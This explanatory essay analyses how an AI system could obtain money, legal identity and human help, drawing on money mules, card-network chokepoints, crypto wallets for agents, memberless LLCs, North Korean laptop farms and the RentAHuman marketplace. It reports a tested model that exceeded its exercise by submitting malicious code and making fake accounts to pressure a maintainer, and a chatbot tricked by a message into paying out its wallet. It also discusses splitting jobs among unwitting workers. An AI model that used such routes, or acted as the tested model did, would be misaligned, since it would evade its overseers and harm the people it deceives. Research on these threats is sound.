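Some people have openly given money to an AI system. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released a chatbot called Truth Terminal on X, where it posted crude jokes and musings about existence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it that summer. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked him for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and another $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. In July he sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to Helm, who wrote about Ayrey for the technology news site The Information, Andreessen was apparently trying to help fund Ayrey's project, which would mean he was backing Ayrey as well as the bot.

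In October somebody else created a cryptocurrency token, GOAT, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Traders pushed the total value of the tokens past $225 million within days, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Admirers had sent some of the tokens to the bot's wallet, and *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) dates its first million dollars to 20 October. That million was a value on paper, because a token with few buyers loses much of its price if a large holder tries to sell.

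Truth Terminal couldn't have sold them anyway. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot could only produce text and memes. The article quotes Ayrey saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or a similar legal entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* describes a stricter arrangement, in which both Ayrey and a "council" had to approve any withdrawal. The two accounts may describe the rules at different dates, but under either, people decided what happened to the money. Protos reported that Ayrey also admitted the bot often relied on human discretion.

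So the bot had a good deal of influence, but it had power over its own fortune only if Ayrey chose to do what it asked. The conditions in which it raised the money would also be hard to repeat. It was the first chatbot to ask a famous investor for a grant in public, and the token appeared when traders were eager to buy anything combining AI with cryptocurrency. If a thousand later chatbots made the same request, each would probably get much less.

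### Bank accounts and money mules

Most money is entries in banks' records. A bank must verify who a client is before serving them, which is called a know-your-customer check, and it can refuse, delay or sometimes recall a payment. Someone who steals by email therefore needs an account that doesn't lead back to them. Many thieves use a money mule, a person whose account receives and passes on money for others. Some mules know what they are doing and take a cut, while others believe they have a job processing payments or are doing a favour for someone they met online.

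The FBI gives an example in which the mule was also a victim. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase sent more than $1.3 million to the mule's account, following instructions in an email that appeared to come from the company handling the sale. The FBI asked the receiving bank to freeze the account and learned that other victims had also paid into it. The account's owner had fallen for a different scam, whose organisers had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account after another fraudulent email. By then the receiving bank knew about the account, so it alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

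Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits online bank theft. Banks can reverse most transfers between accounts once a customer complains, so the thief needs a mule to turn the transfer into cash or another irreversible form of payment. When the bank takes back the original transfer, the mule has to cover the loss and the thief keeps the proceeds. By their argument, a thief with a million stolen passwords and ten mules can rob only as many customers as the ten mules can handle.

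Mules also protect the people who direct them. In a 2023 operation that Europol coordinated, police identified 10,759 money mules but only 474 recruiters. Most mules know little that would help an investigator, often just a name on a messaging app.

A money mule's account is the part of the banking system that an AI system could most easily get by sending messages. The AI can't pass a check that requires a face and a passport, but it can look for someone who already has and who will move money for it. Criminals recruit mules almost entirely by text, with job advertisements and romantic messages, and AI is good at long conversations. Keeping the money would be harder. The mule can withdraw it, and an agent with no legal claim to the account can't complain to the bank. An account that suddenly receives large transfers from strangers may last only days, so mules suit a thief who wants to move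 money quickly better than an agent that has to pay rent every month.

### The purchases behind *Click Trajectories*

Taking payment by card requires more institutions than receiving a transfer. When a customer buys something online, the seller sends the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank, often through a payment processor. The acquiring bank uses the Visa or Mastercard network to ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. If the customer's bank approves, the money moves later, in a step called settlement. The acquiring bank has to refund customers if the seller disappears, so it has reason to care who the seller is.

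In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which of the many businesses behind junk email would be hardest to replace. They gathered almost a billion web addresses from spam that arrived between August and October 2010, and their software visited the sites and grouped those with similar pages. They focused on medicines, replica luxury goods such as watches, and counterfeit software. They found only 45 sales programmes behind about 69,000 website names. Each programme ran many shops and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

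The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which included a number identifying each seller's bank. Of the 120 payments, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, and all but seven of the settled orders arrived. Any medicines they ordered were non-prescription, and they already had licences for any software they ordered. They spent no more than $277 with any one sales programme.

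One order shows how many businesses a single email could involve. On 27 October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link led to a site whose domain name came from a Russian registrar, with one supporting server in China and another in Brazil. A payment page on a computer in Turkey took the card details, and a bank in Azerbaijan received the money. Ten days later a packet of pills arrived from Chennai in India.

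The 76 authorised payments went through only 13 banks. Most of the medicine programmes used one bank in Azerbaijan and another in Latvia, while most of the replicas and herbal products went through a bank in St Kitts. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

The banks stood out because they were harder to replace than the other services, some of which were also dominated by a few companies.

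| What the sellers needed | Concentration in 2010 | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Website names | One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% | Under $1 each in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company hosted just over 10% | From about $30 a month, from thousands of suppliers |
| Goods to ship | 13 suppliers for the physical goods bought | Probably easy |
| Acquiring banks | Three banks served over 95% | Days or weeks of checks, from the few banks willing |

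The researchers kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many of the programmes still used the same bank, and those that had moved almost always went to another bank on the original list. Only one new bank appeared. This is good evidence that few banks would take such customers. The 95% figure assumes that all shops in a programme used the same bank, because the researchers couldn't buy from every site. Their purchases fitted that assumption with two exceptions.

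Acquiring banks did very well on the three tests for a chokepoint. Almost every sale depended on one, there were few substitutes, and anyone with a prepaid card could find out which bank a shop used. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain payments to banks on a list, which investigators could update faster than sellers could find new banks.

### What the card networks did

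In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk sellers, raised its fines and required banks that signed up such sellers to have at least $100 million in capital. Brand owners had also agreed a complaints procedure with the card networks. A company that suspected a site of selling counterfeits could place a test order and report the site, and the network would find the seller's bank and tell it to act or pay a fine. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind *Click Trajectories*, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the procedure needed no judge or police officer.

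In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years. Persistent complaints by brand owners almost wiped out credit card sales of counterfeit software. The campaign against pharmacies was less careful and had a weaker effect, but some programmes still closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders went through. One advertiser complained online that "Visa is burning us with napalm".

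Besides facing a delay in finding another bank, a seller who lost an account could lose all the money its processor was holding. Processors that took high-risk sellers often held back 10% of each seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines, which sometimes came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. By comparison, someone who lost a website name could replace it the same day for a few dollars.

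The sellers and their processors adapted. McCoy explained in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* that by 2016, rogue processors were blocking investigators' test purchases while letting real customers through, and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators. This made the third test harder to meet, since a bank is easy to pressure only if someone can identify it. According to *How Criminal Merchants Launder Card Payments*, in the trade publication Nilson Report, the networks' problem with fraudulent sellers has worsened in recent years.

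The procedure also depends on who complains. A drug company has lawyers, money and a reason to keep placing test orders, but most cheated customers do not. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* argued that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down businesses that scam consumers. One of its examples was MOBE, a company selling business courses, where one customer spent $70,000 and had almost nothing to show for it. Visa tells even brand owners to settle a genuine dispute over whether a sale was lawful with the seller or its bank, and may require them to cover Visa's legal costs.

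An AI system that sold translations or computer code would probably not attract such complaints. Investigators could recognise the pharmacies from what they sold, whereas lawful work looks the same whatever its seller plans to do with the proceeds. Getting an account to accept card payments has also become quicker since 2011. A small business can sign up online with a processor such as Stripe, often within a day. But the processor still asks for a legal name and a bank account, which an AI system would have difficulty providing.

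### How much anti-money-laundering checks catch

Governments require banks to identify their customers and to watch for criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated that authorities in the European Union froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated about 1.1%. These figures are rough because nobody really knows how much criminals earn. But even if the estimates of criminal income were five times too high, the share confiscated in the EU would be under 6%.

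A bank that suspects a customer must send the authorities a confidential suspicious-activity report. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of these in the 2023 financial year. Most seem to get no follow-up. Europol reported in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of such reports further. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American industry group, law enforcement contacted the median bank about roughly 4% of its reports. The institute had a reason to publicise a low number, since banks would like to file fewer reports, but Europol did not. Laundering is rare among ordinary payments, so even a careful bank will report many innocent customers.

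A report may still be useful years later, when investigators search for a name. In the early 2020s, more than 80% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators recommended for prosecution involved someone named in a report that financial institutions had filed under the same law. Those reports include routine notices of large cash transactions, and the figure doesn't show how often they changed the outcome. But it does suggest that the reports are more useful for supporting existing investigations than for prompting new ones.

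The FBI's record on freezing fraudulent transfers looks far better. When a victim complains quickly enough, a team at the bureau asks the receiving bank to hold the money. If the money has already moved, the team tries to follow it to the next account. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million (58%).

But these were 3,900 cases in a year with more than a million complaints. The frozen money came to about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year, and frozen money is not necessarily returned to victims. The 58% applies to cases in which a victim noticed in time and could name the account.

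If an AI agent stole money, the victim might go to the FBI the same afternoon, but nobody would have a reason to complain about an agent that received gifts or earned money from satisfied customers. A bank would then have to notice the account from its pattern of payments alone, which is the least effective kind of detection.

Seizure figures, however, leave out much of what the checks achieve. The counterfeit software sellers lost their business mainly because banks refused to serve them, and no statistic on confiscated money would include the sales they never made. No one counts the people who give up after a bank turns them away, either. The checks seem better at keeping some customers out, or making them pay more, than at finding criminal money already in the banking system.

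### Wallets, exchanges and cards for AI agents

Cryptocurrency lets its holder keep money without a bank. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, which is essentially a very long secret number, can send the wallet's contents to someone else. A program can store that number and use it to sign payments, so an AI system can hold cryptocurrency without an identity check, although it can't hold a bank account.

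Cryptocurrency weakens the rule that a message can't hold money, but it doesn't remove the need for an intermediary. The key to a wallet has to be stored on a computer, and the computer's owner can usually copy the key or switch off the program that uses it. An AI system with a wallet on rented servers depends on the company that rents them out.

The agent also needs sellers who accept the cryptocurrency in its wallet. Companies called crypto exchanges swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money and pay it into a bank account. The large ones check their customers' identities much as banks do. Cryptocurrency transactions are mostly public, so investigators can follow coins from wallet to wallet until they reach an exchange, which may know the customer's name. Issuers of the main stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value against the dollar, can freeze them in a particular wallet.

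None of this has stopped criminals from using cryptocurrency on a large scale. The FBI links it to $11.4 billion of reported losses in 2025, more than half of the total. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that investment fraud involving cryptocurrency accounted for $7.2 billion. In 2010 a seller of fake watches who lost a card account had few other ways to take money from Americans. Today scammers persuade victims to open an exchange account and send coins from it. For fraud at least, acquiring banks are less of a chokepoint than they were in *Click Trajectories*.

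Companies now build wallets specifically for AI agents. In February 2026 the American exchange Coinbase released a tool to "give any agent a wallet", which would let agents hold funds, make payments and trade. The writer Molly White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* with a mock instruction telling these agents that their best investment was to send everything to her.

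An agent that acts on messages can be tricked by them into giving away its money. In November 2024 the makers of a chatbot named Freysa told it never to release the money in its wallet, then charged people a fee for each attempt to persuade it otherwise. The 482nd message tricked it into paying out about $47,000. Newer models are harder to fool, but anyone can write to a public agent as many times as they like, and unlike a human treasurer, the agent may have no colleague to consult before it pays.

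AI agents can also pay by card in 2026, but not in their own names. Visa and Mastercard announced schemes for this in April 2025. A customer authorises an agent to shop, and the agent receives a token, a substitute for the card number, which works only within limits the customer has approved. Google announced a protocol that September in which the customer's permission is a digitally signed record, so a shop can later prove what the customer agreed to. In each case the payment comes from a person or company that has already passed a bank's checks. That customer gets the bill, can dispute it and can withdraw the permission.

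Such a card is very useful to an agent whose owner wants it to buy things, but much less useful to one acting against its owner's wishes. That agent might overspend, or hide a purchase among many legitimate ones, but the owner receives the statement. The agent could avoid this by persuading a stranger to authorise a card for it instead. The stranger would then be doing much the same job as a money mule, and could likewise stop paying.

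An agent can pay from a crypto wallet without attaching any person's name. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a system that lets a program pay a website in stablecoins when it requests a page or service, without opening an account there. If the agent holds its own key, the seller may learn nothing about it except that the payment arrived. Some sellers, particularly of data and other digital services, require nothing more, and a few companies that rent out computing power also accept cryptocurrency without asking for identification.

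An anonymous wallet can already pay for many things delivered over the internet, including some of what an AI system needs to keep running. It is much less useful for renting an office, paying staff through a payroll or buying a building, because the other party needs a named person or company to sign the contract and to sue if something goes wrong.

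## Legal identity: companies, front people and borrowed names

Software can't be sued over a broken promise, so the person it was made to has to find a person or company behind the software. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that the airline would refund part of a fare after the flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

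American law is much the same. A program can make a binding contract that nobody has read, but the contract binds the person or company using the program. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (Powell) explains that only a person can be a principal or an agent under the law of agency, which governs how one party acts for another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that the law treats AI as software or property, and that an AI agent needs a user's card details or logins to hire someone online.

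An AI system without a willing user therefore couldn't sue a landlord who kept its deposit or be sued for unpaid rent, which gives landlords a good reason not to sign a lease with it. Employment is stricter still, because American employers must inspect documents that prove a new worker's identity and right to work, and then report the wages under that worker's name and Social Security number.

### What a company supplies

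People who don't want their own names on a contract usually form a company. A company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it remains the same legal person when its owners or managers change. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) found places where forming a company took an hour and others where it cost $70.

American states require a company to have a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address that accepts lawsuits and other court papers on the company's behalf. The agent does not run the company or vouch for it, and thousands of companies can share the same agent.

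Some companies also use a nominee director, who sits on the board in name only and signs documents on someone else's instructions. The work is often lawful, but it makes the director a front person, someone who lends a name, face or signature so that another can act unseen. Sark, a Channel Island with about 575 inhabitants, once specialised in providing nominee directors. According to a 1998 review for the British government, the islanders held an estimated 15,000 directorships, and three of them held between 1,600 and 3,000 each. Nobody can oversee 3,000 companies, so these directors were in effect selling their signatures, which customers could buy by post.

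The arrangement's weakness is that the director's powers are real. A nominee can refuse to sign or can sell the company's property, and an agent that has stayed hidden will find it hard to object in court.

### Shawn Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already lets software run a company with no people in it. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), which is owned by "members" and makes decisions according to a private contract called the operating agreement.

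Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps that would let a program act through a company. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The company then takes ownership of the program and the computers it runs on. Finally, the founder leaves, so the LLC has no members but the program's decisions still have legal effect. Through the LLC, the program could own a building or hire a lawyer, although no court would regard the program itself as a person.

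For states that require every LLC to have a member, Bayern describes a variation in which the founder sets up two companies, makes each the only member of the other, and then leaves both. Another variation keeps human members but makes them powerless. A company might have 1,000 members, scattered strangers who were each paid a small fee to join, and a rule that 990 of them must agree to any change. If 20 have promised to vote no, the other 980 cannot change anything.

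Only one state would have to permit this, because American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern (2019) concluded on an Oxford law blog that autonomous entities were "already out of the bag".

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thought it was dangerous to let software control a company. A program can never rely on an invented human identity, because someone may discover that the person doesn't exist, and business partners expect to meet the same person again, whereas a company can send a different employee every time without raising suspicion. LoPucki also worried about deterrence, because the police can threaten to imprison the people who control an ordinary company, but a company controlled only by software has nobody to threaten. The software can also form copies of the company in other jurisdictions before a court closes the first.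 To test how closely officials looked, LoPucki applied to register a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and was managed by an LLC, and the state accepted it.

In a 2015 article that LoPucki quotes, Bayern argued that empty companies pose little danger because they give software little that it couldn't get from "a single willing collaborator" who is already a legal person. LoPucki replied that a collaborator has a conscience and can go to jail.

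An AI system trying to gain power by sending messages would still need a collaborator to use Bayern's method, because a founder has to file the papers and put the program in charge. The founder then leaves, so the company has no members. Bayern acknowledges that an ordinary sole member could rewrite the operating agreement the next day and keep the money, but a founder who has left can no longer do this. The method's main benefit would therefore be to protect the AI system from its own front person, which would be very valuable if the method worked.

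### Whether courts and banks would go along

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that courts would refuse to recognise an LLC with no members. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and LLC laws refer throughout to members and managers, so in his view an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that definitions don't override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules allow an LLC to continue for a time with no members.

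Bayern is probably right that the law lets a company go without an owner for a time, but the argument that it can do so forever is less persuasive. These rules mainly help when a sole owner dies and the heirs need time to take over, so they only weakly support a company designed never to have an owner again. The pair of companies that own each other is harder to attack because each has a member, though a judge might still decide that the legislature never intended to allow it.

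But somebody would have to bring the case first. Operating agreements are usually private, and the certificate filed with the state may contain little more than the company's name, address and registered agent. Bayern doubts that an outsider would even discover the arrangement.

Dealing with banks is a bigger obstacle. Since 2018 American banks have had to ask most companies opening an account to name an individual who controls or manages them. The tax authorities also require a named individual before they issue the number a company needs to pay staff. An empty LLC could hire a manager and truthfully give that person's name, but it would then depend on an employee who could take all the money in the account.

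### Laws on AI personhood

A few American states have passed laws against treating AI as a person. Idaho's 2022 law also denies personhood to animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, as well as for bodies of water, plants and the weather.

These laws stop a court from ruling that a chatbot owns a house. They do much less to prevent Bayern's method, in which the company is the legal person and the software makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses that method more directly, since it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

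Wyoming, by contrast, has let LLCs register as "decentralized autonomous organizations" since 2021. Code on a blockchain can partly manage these companies, but they still have members.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a compromise called the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The scheme is partly meant to tie each action by an AI to a human who can answer for it. This might make honest AI systems easier to deal with. An AI system trying to hide would still look for a front person to act as owner, so the scheme's value would depend on how well somebody checked the owners.

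### Who checks the owners

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies tell the Treasury who owns or controls them. The Treasury expected reports from more than 32 million companies, and the requirement took effect in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there. A bank is therefore often the first institution to ask who controls a domestic LLC.

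Britain has become stricter. For years its company registry, Companies House, accepted whatever names people sent. In 2013 a businessman named Kevin Brewer registered a company with the government minister Vince Cable as a director, without Cable's permission, to show how easy it was. Brewer told the authorities, and in 2018 he became the first person they successfully prosecuted for this kind of false filing. Since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, usually by matching their face to a passport or similar document, while existing directors had a one-year transition period. British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. These checks should make it much harder to register an invented person as a director, though a real person acting as a front can still pass them.

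European Union countries keep ownership registers too, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to the general public. Rules adopted in 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

### North Korea's remote workers

The best evidence on borrowed identities comes from people who deal with their employers only online. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad, mostly to China and Russia, where they take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. A 2022 advisory from the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI estimated that some earn more than $300,000 a year and that their government keeps up to 90% of their wages.

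They can often do the work well enough to keep a job. But sanctions forbid American companies to employ them, so they depend on helpers to make them look like somebody else.

An agent without a body first needs a name. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, stole the identities of Americans and sold them to workers who used them to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. He received a five-year sentence and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. A stolen identity has an advantage over an invented one because it comes with a real Social Security number and history.

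The employer then posts a laptop to its new employee. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *DOJ's Big Win in N. Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026) explains that the laptop goes to the address of a helper, who lets the worker control it from abroad. To the employer, the work seems to come from an American home. A house with many such laptops is known as a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. In 2020 a stranger wrote to her on LinkedIn and asked her to be the American "face" of a company. Over about three years she helped workers get jobs at 309 American businesses using 68 stolen identities, received their wages and posted 49 devices abroad. When agents searched her home in October 2023, they found more than 90 laptops, with notes matching each one to a company and an identity. To recruit someone the same way, an AI system would have to send roughly the same kind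 of message that the stranger sent Chapman.

Some hiring checks require a physical person. Minh Phuong Vong, a Maryland man, showed his own driving licence and passport in a video interview for a software job on a government contract, but someone in China did the work. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four more Americans, two of whom had taken drug tests on behalf of overseas workers.

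The network run by Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang in New Jersey combined most of these services. It used the identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The men also set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts that made the workers look like employees of an American contractor. They and four other American helpers earned about $696,000 from a scheme that brought in more than $5 million, so the services cost the workers roughly 14% of their revenue.

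Moving the money out required more helpers. In October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned two Russians, accusing each of laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency that the workers had earned (Greig 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). It also named a North Korean manager in Russia whose job was to monitor the workers and make sure they met their earnings targets.

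### What the prosecutions have achieved

American prosecutors have moved quickly against the helpers. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced an operation across 16 states that seized 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. In 2026 Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who hosted laptops in separate schemes, each received an 18-month sentence. These were the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* gives the two schemes' combined revenue.

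In October, the Justice Department (2026) announced its latest round of charges, against 14 people, over a North Korean remote work scheme (Otto, 2026). Prosecutors say that two Americans, who have been arrested, helped North Koreans earn money through the scheme, and that a third, who has not been charged, ran a shell company for it.

| Helpers | American companies | Revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
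| Chapman | 309 | More than $17 million | 102 months |
| Wang and Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Knoot and Prince | Almost 70 | $1.2 million | 18 months each |
| October 2026 charges | About 70 | More than $3 million | 14 people charged |

The schemes in the table brought in about $26 million in total over several years. In 2024, a United Nations panel reported an estimate that North Korea's IT workers earn between $250 million and $600 million a year worldwide. The estimate is rough, but even at its low end, the schemes' total is about a tenth of one year's earnings.

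The revenue per company is also fairly low, at about $55,000 in Chapman's case and $17,000 for Knoot and Prince. An American software developer often earns over $100,000 a year, so most of these jobs probably lasted months rather than years. A worker who loses a job can use the same name and helper to apply for another.

Law enforcement agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and took 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). That is fewer than five per home, compared with more than 90 in Chapman's. The organisers may have started to spread the machines out so that each search would find fewer of them. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reported that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

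### How employers noticed

Checks before hiring have often failed. KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains other companies' staff to recognise fraud, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check. The applicant had used an American's stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. A background check can show that the American has no criminal record, but it cannot show that the applicant is the same person.

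KnowBe4 found out because the new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the company's security staff cut it off the same day. Amazon caught another worker in 2025 because keystrokes on a laptop in Arizona took slightly too long to reach the company, suggesting that somebody was typing from much farther away. Both companies noticed something wrong with the laptop rather than with the person using it. KnowBe4 would have had much less to notice if the worker had done the job without loading malware.

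Once someone has noticed one of the jobs, the helpers are easier to investigate because they have homes and tax records and sign for parcels. The laptops in one helper's house can lead investigators to dozens of employers, which is the main drawback of sharing a helper among many workers.

AI already does part of the workers' job. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of the workers seemed unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without its Claude models. Current models could do many of these jobs alone, but they still couldn't supply what the workers bought from Chapman, Didenko and the Wangs.

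North Korea also had advantages that an AI system would lack. Its workers could show their faces in interviews, and Kejia Wang travelled to China to meet some of the people he was working with. An AI system could generate a face for a video call, but it would still need someone to take the drug test. But Chapman's case suggests that it wouldn't need a government's backing to find a first helper.

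### Invented people in a software project

An AI system can also invent people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

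In the most serious case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer spotted and rejected the code, according to AISI's statement in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The fake accounts made one system look like several people who agreed, but none of them could have signed a lease or opened a bank account. They also had no authority in the project, so the maintainer was able to ignore them all.

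A similar campaign, apparently run by people, had succeeded a few years earlier. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. The following year, several other accounts, probably fake, complained that the tool's only maintainer was too slow and urged him to bring in help. He was tired and Jia Tan had been useful for months, so he eventually shared control of the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have given its makers access to many computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it the next month while investigating why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

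Jia Tan did this without a passport, a company or a bank account, because the project did not require one. Software projects routinely give contributors control based on their past work, and an AI system can do good work under an invented name indefinitely. But the position lasted only while other people trusted the account. GitHub suspended the account after Freund published his findings, and nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

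## Hired hands: strangers paid to do single tasks

Jia Tan could do everything from a keyboard, but an agent that wants a parcel collected or a machine plugged in needs somebody to do it in person. The simplest way is to pay a stranger for an hour's work. The stranger doesn't have to believe in anything or stay loyal for long. If most people would refuse to help with the agent's real purpose, the agent can divide the job so that each worker sees only a harmless piece.

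### Dividing a job

Suppose an agent wants a server running in a rented room. It could pay one person to view the room and photograph the sockets, another to sign for the delivery, and a third to carry the server upstairs, plug it in and send a picture of its lights. Each would be running an ordinary errand, and only the agent would know how the three fit together.

However, workers who don't know the purpose can't use their judgment. If the room turns out to have no internet connection, the third worker will probably plug in the server, take the picture and leave. The organiser has to foresee such problems and say in the instructions how to handle them. The tasks also have to be done in order, so one person who doesn't turn up can hold up everyone else. The organiser can't see the result and has to rely on a photograph, which may be old or show a different room. Sending somebody else to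 look means another fee and another witness.

Hiring backup workers makes a job more likely to succeed but also more likely to be reported. If a job needs six workers and each has a 90% chance of doing the task properly, all six succeed about 53% of the time. Hiring two people for each task raises that to about 94%, provided their failures are unrelated. But if each worker also has a 5% chance of reporting the job to the police or the website, going from six workers to twelve raises the chance of at least one report from about 26% to 46%.

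The chance that a worker will report a job to the police depends mostly on how odd their task looks. Someone paid to phone a library and ask about its opening hours has nothing to report. Splitting a job into smaller tasks makes each one look more innocent but requires more workers, so it helps most when every task is commonplace. It helps much less when one task is plainly a crime, because someone still has to do it.

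### A marketplace for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. A requester posts a task, people apply, and the site holds the payment until the requester approves proof of the work. By early December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, though many of those people may have signed up once and never returned.

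In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered under $10. The median listing had 29 applications, so an agent with a small budget would have had plenty of applicants to choose from.

It is harder to tell how much work anyone did. Only 85 of the 303 listings had a status of assigned, completed or partially filled, so Mehta and Deshkumar can't be right when they say in their text that 295 listings, or 97.4%, were wholly or partly filled. The 295 are evidently places for individual workers, and a single listing can offer hundreds of those. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, so workers had filled about 2.4% of them. A table in the same paper gives the share as 0.8%. By either figure, far more people were looking for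 work on the site than doing it.

Requesters could also cheat. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and never received a reply or any money. Some requesters may have been collecting free work this way, but this only works for tasks that a person can finish while applying.

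The researchers sorted the abuse they found into six kinds:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | $10 | Phoning a library to confirm its hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating batches of email accounts |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through the poster's link |
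| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passcodes |

The job interviews resemble the services that North Korean workers bought from their American helpers. "Abuse" is a broad word for some of the other tasks, such as calling a library to ask when it opens, which is harmless in itself. Mehta and Deshkumar included those calls because a program was posting the requests and collecting the answers, and someone could use the same method to find out when a building is empty.

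Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules for spotting abusive listings, based on signs such as requests to make contact outside the site or very large numbers of places at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which the researchers judged 51 abusive and one harmless. That score probably overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings, tested them on the same listings, and left obvious spam out of the count of false alarms. The total of 51 is also hard to reconcile with the table, whose six kinds add up to only 35. Still, the results show that many early posters made no effort to hide what they wanted, and that the site wasn't doing even basic screening.

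### How many of the requesters were AI systems

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings, or 32.7%, came through programmatic channels, meaning that software submitted them instead of a person filling in a web form. Of these, 52 came through a general connection for programs and 47 through one designed for AI models.

As the researchers point out, a "programmatic" request isn't necessarily autonomous. A person can write a request and have a script post it, or tell an AI model exactly what to ask for and have it post the listing. In both cases a person decided to hire someone, and the software only delivered the request.

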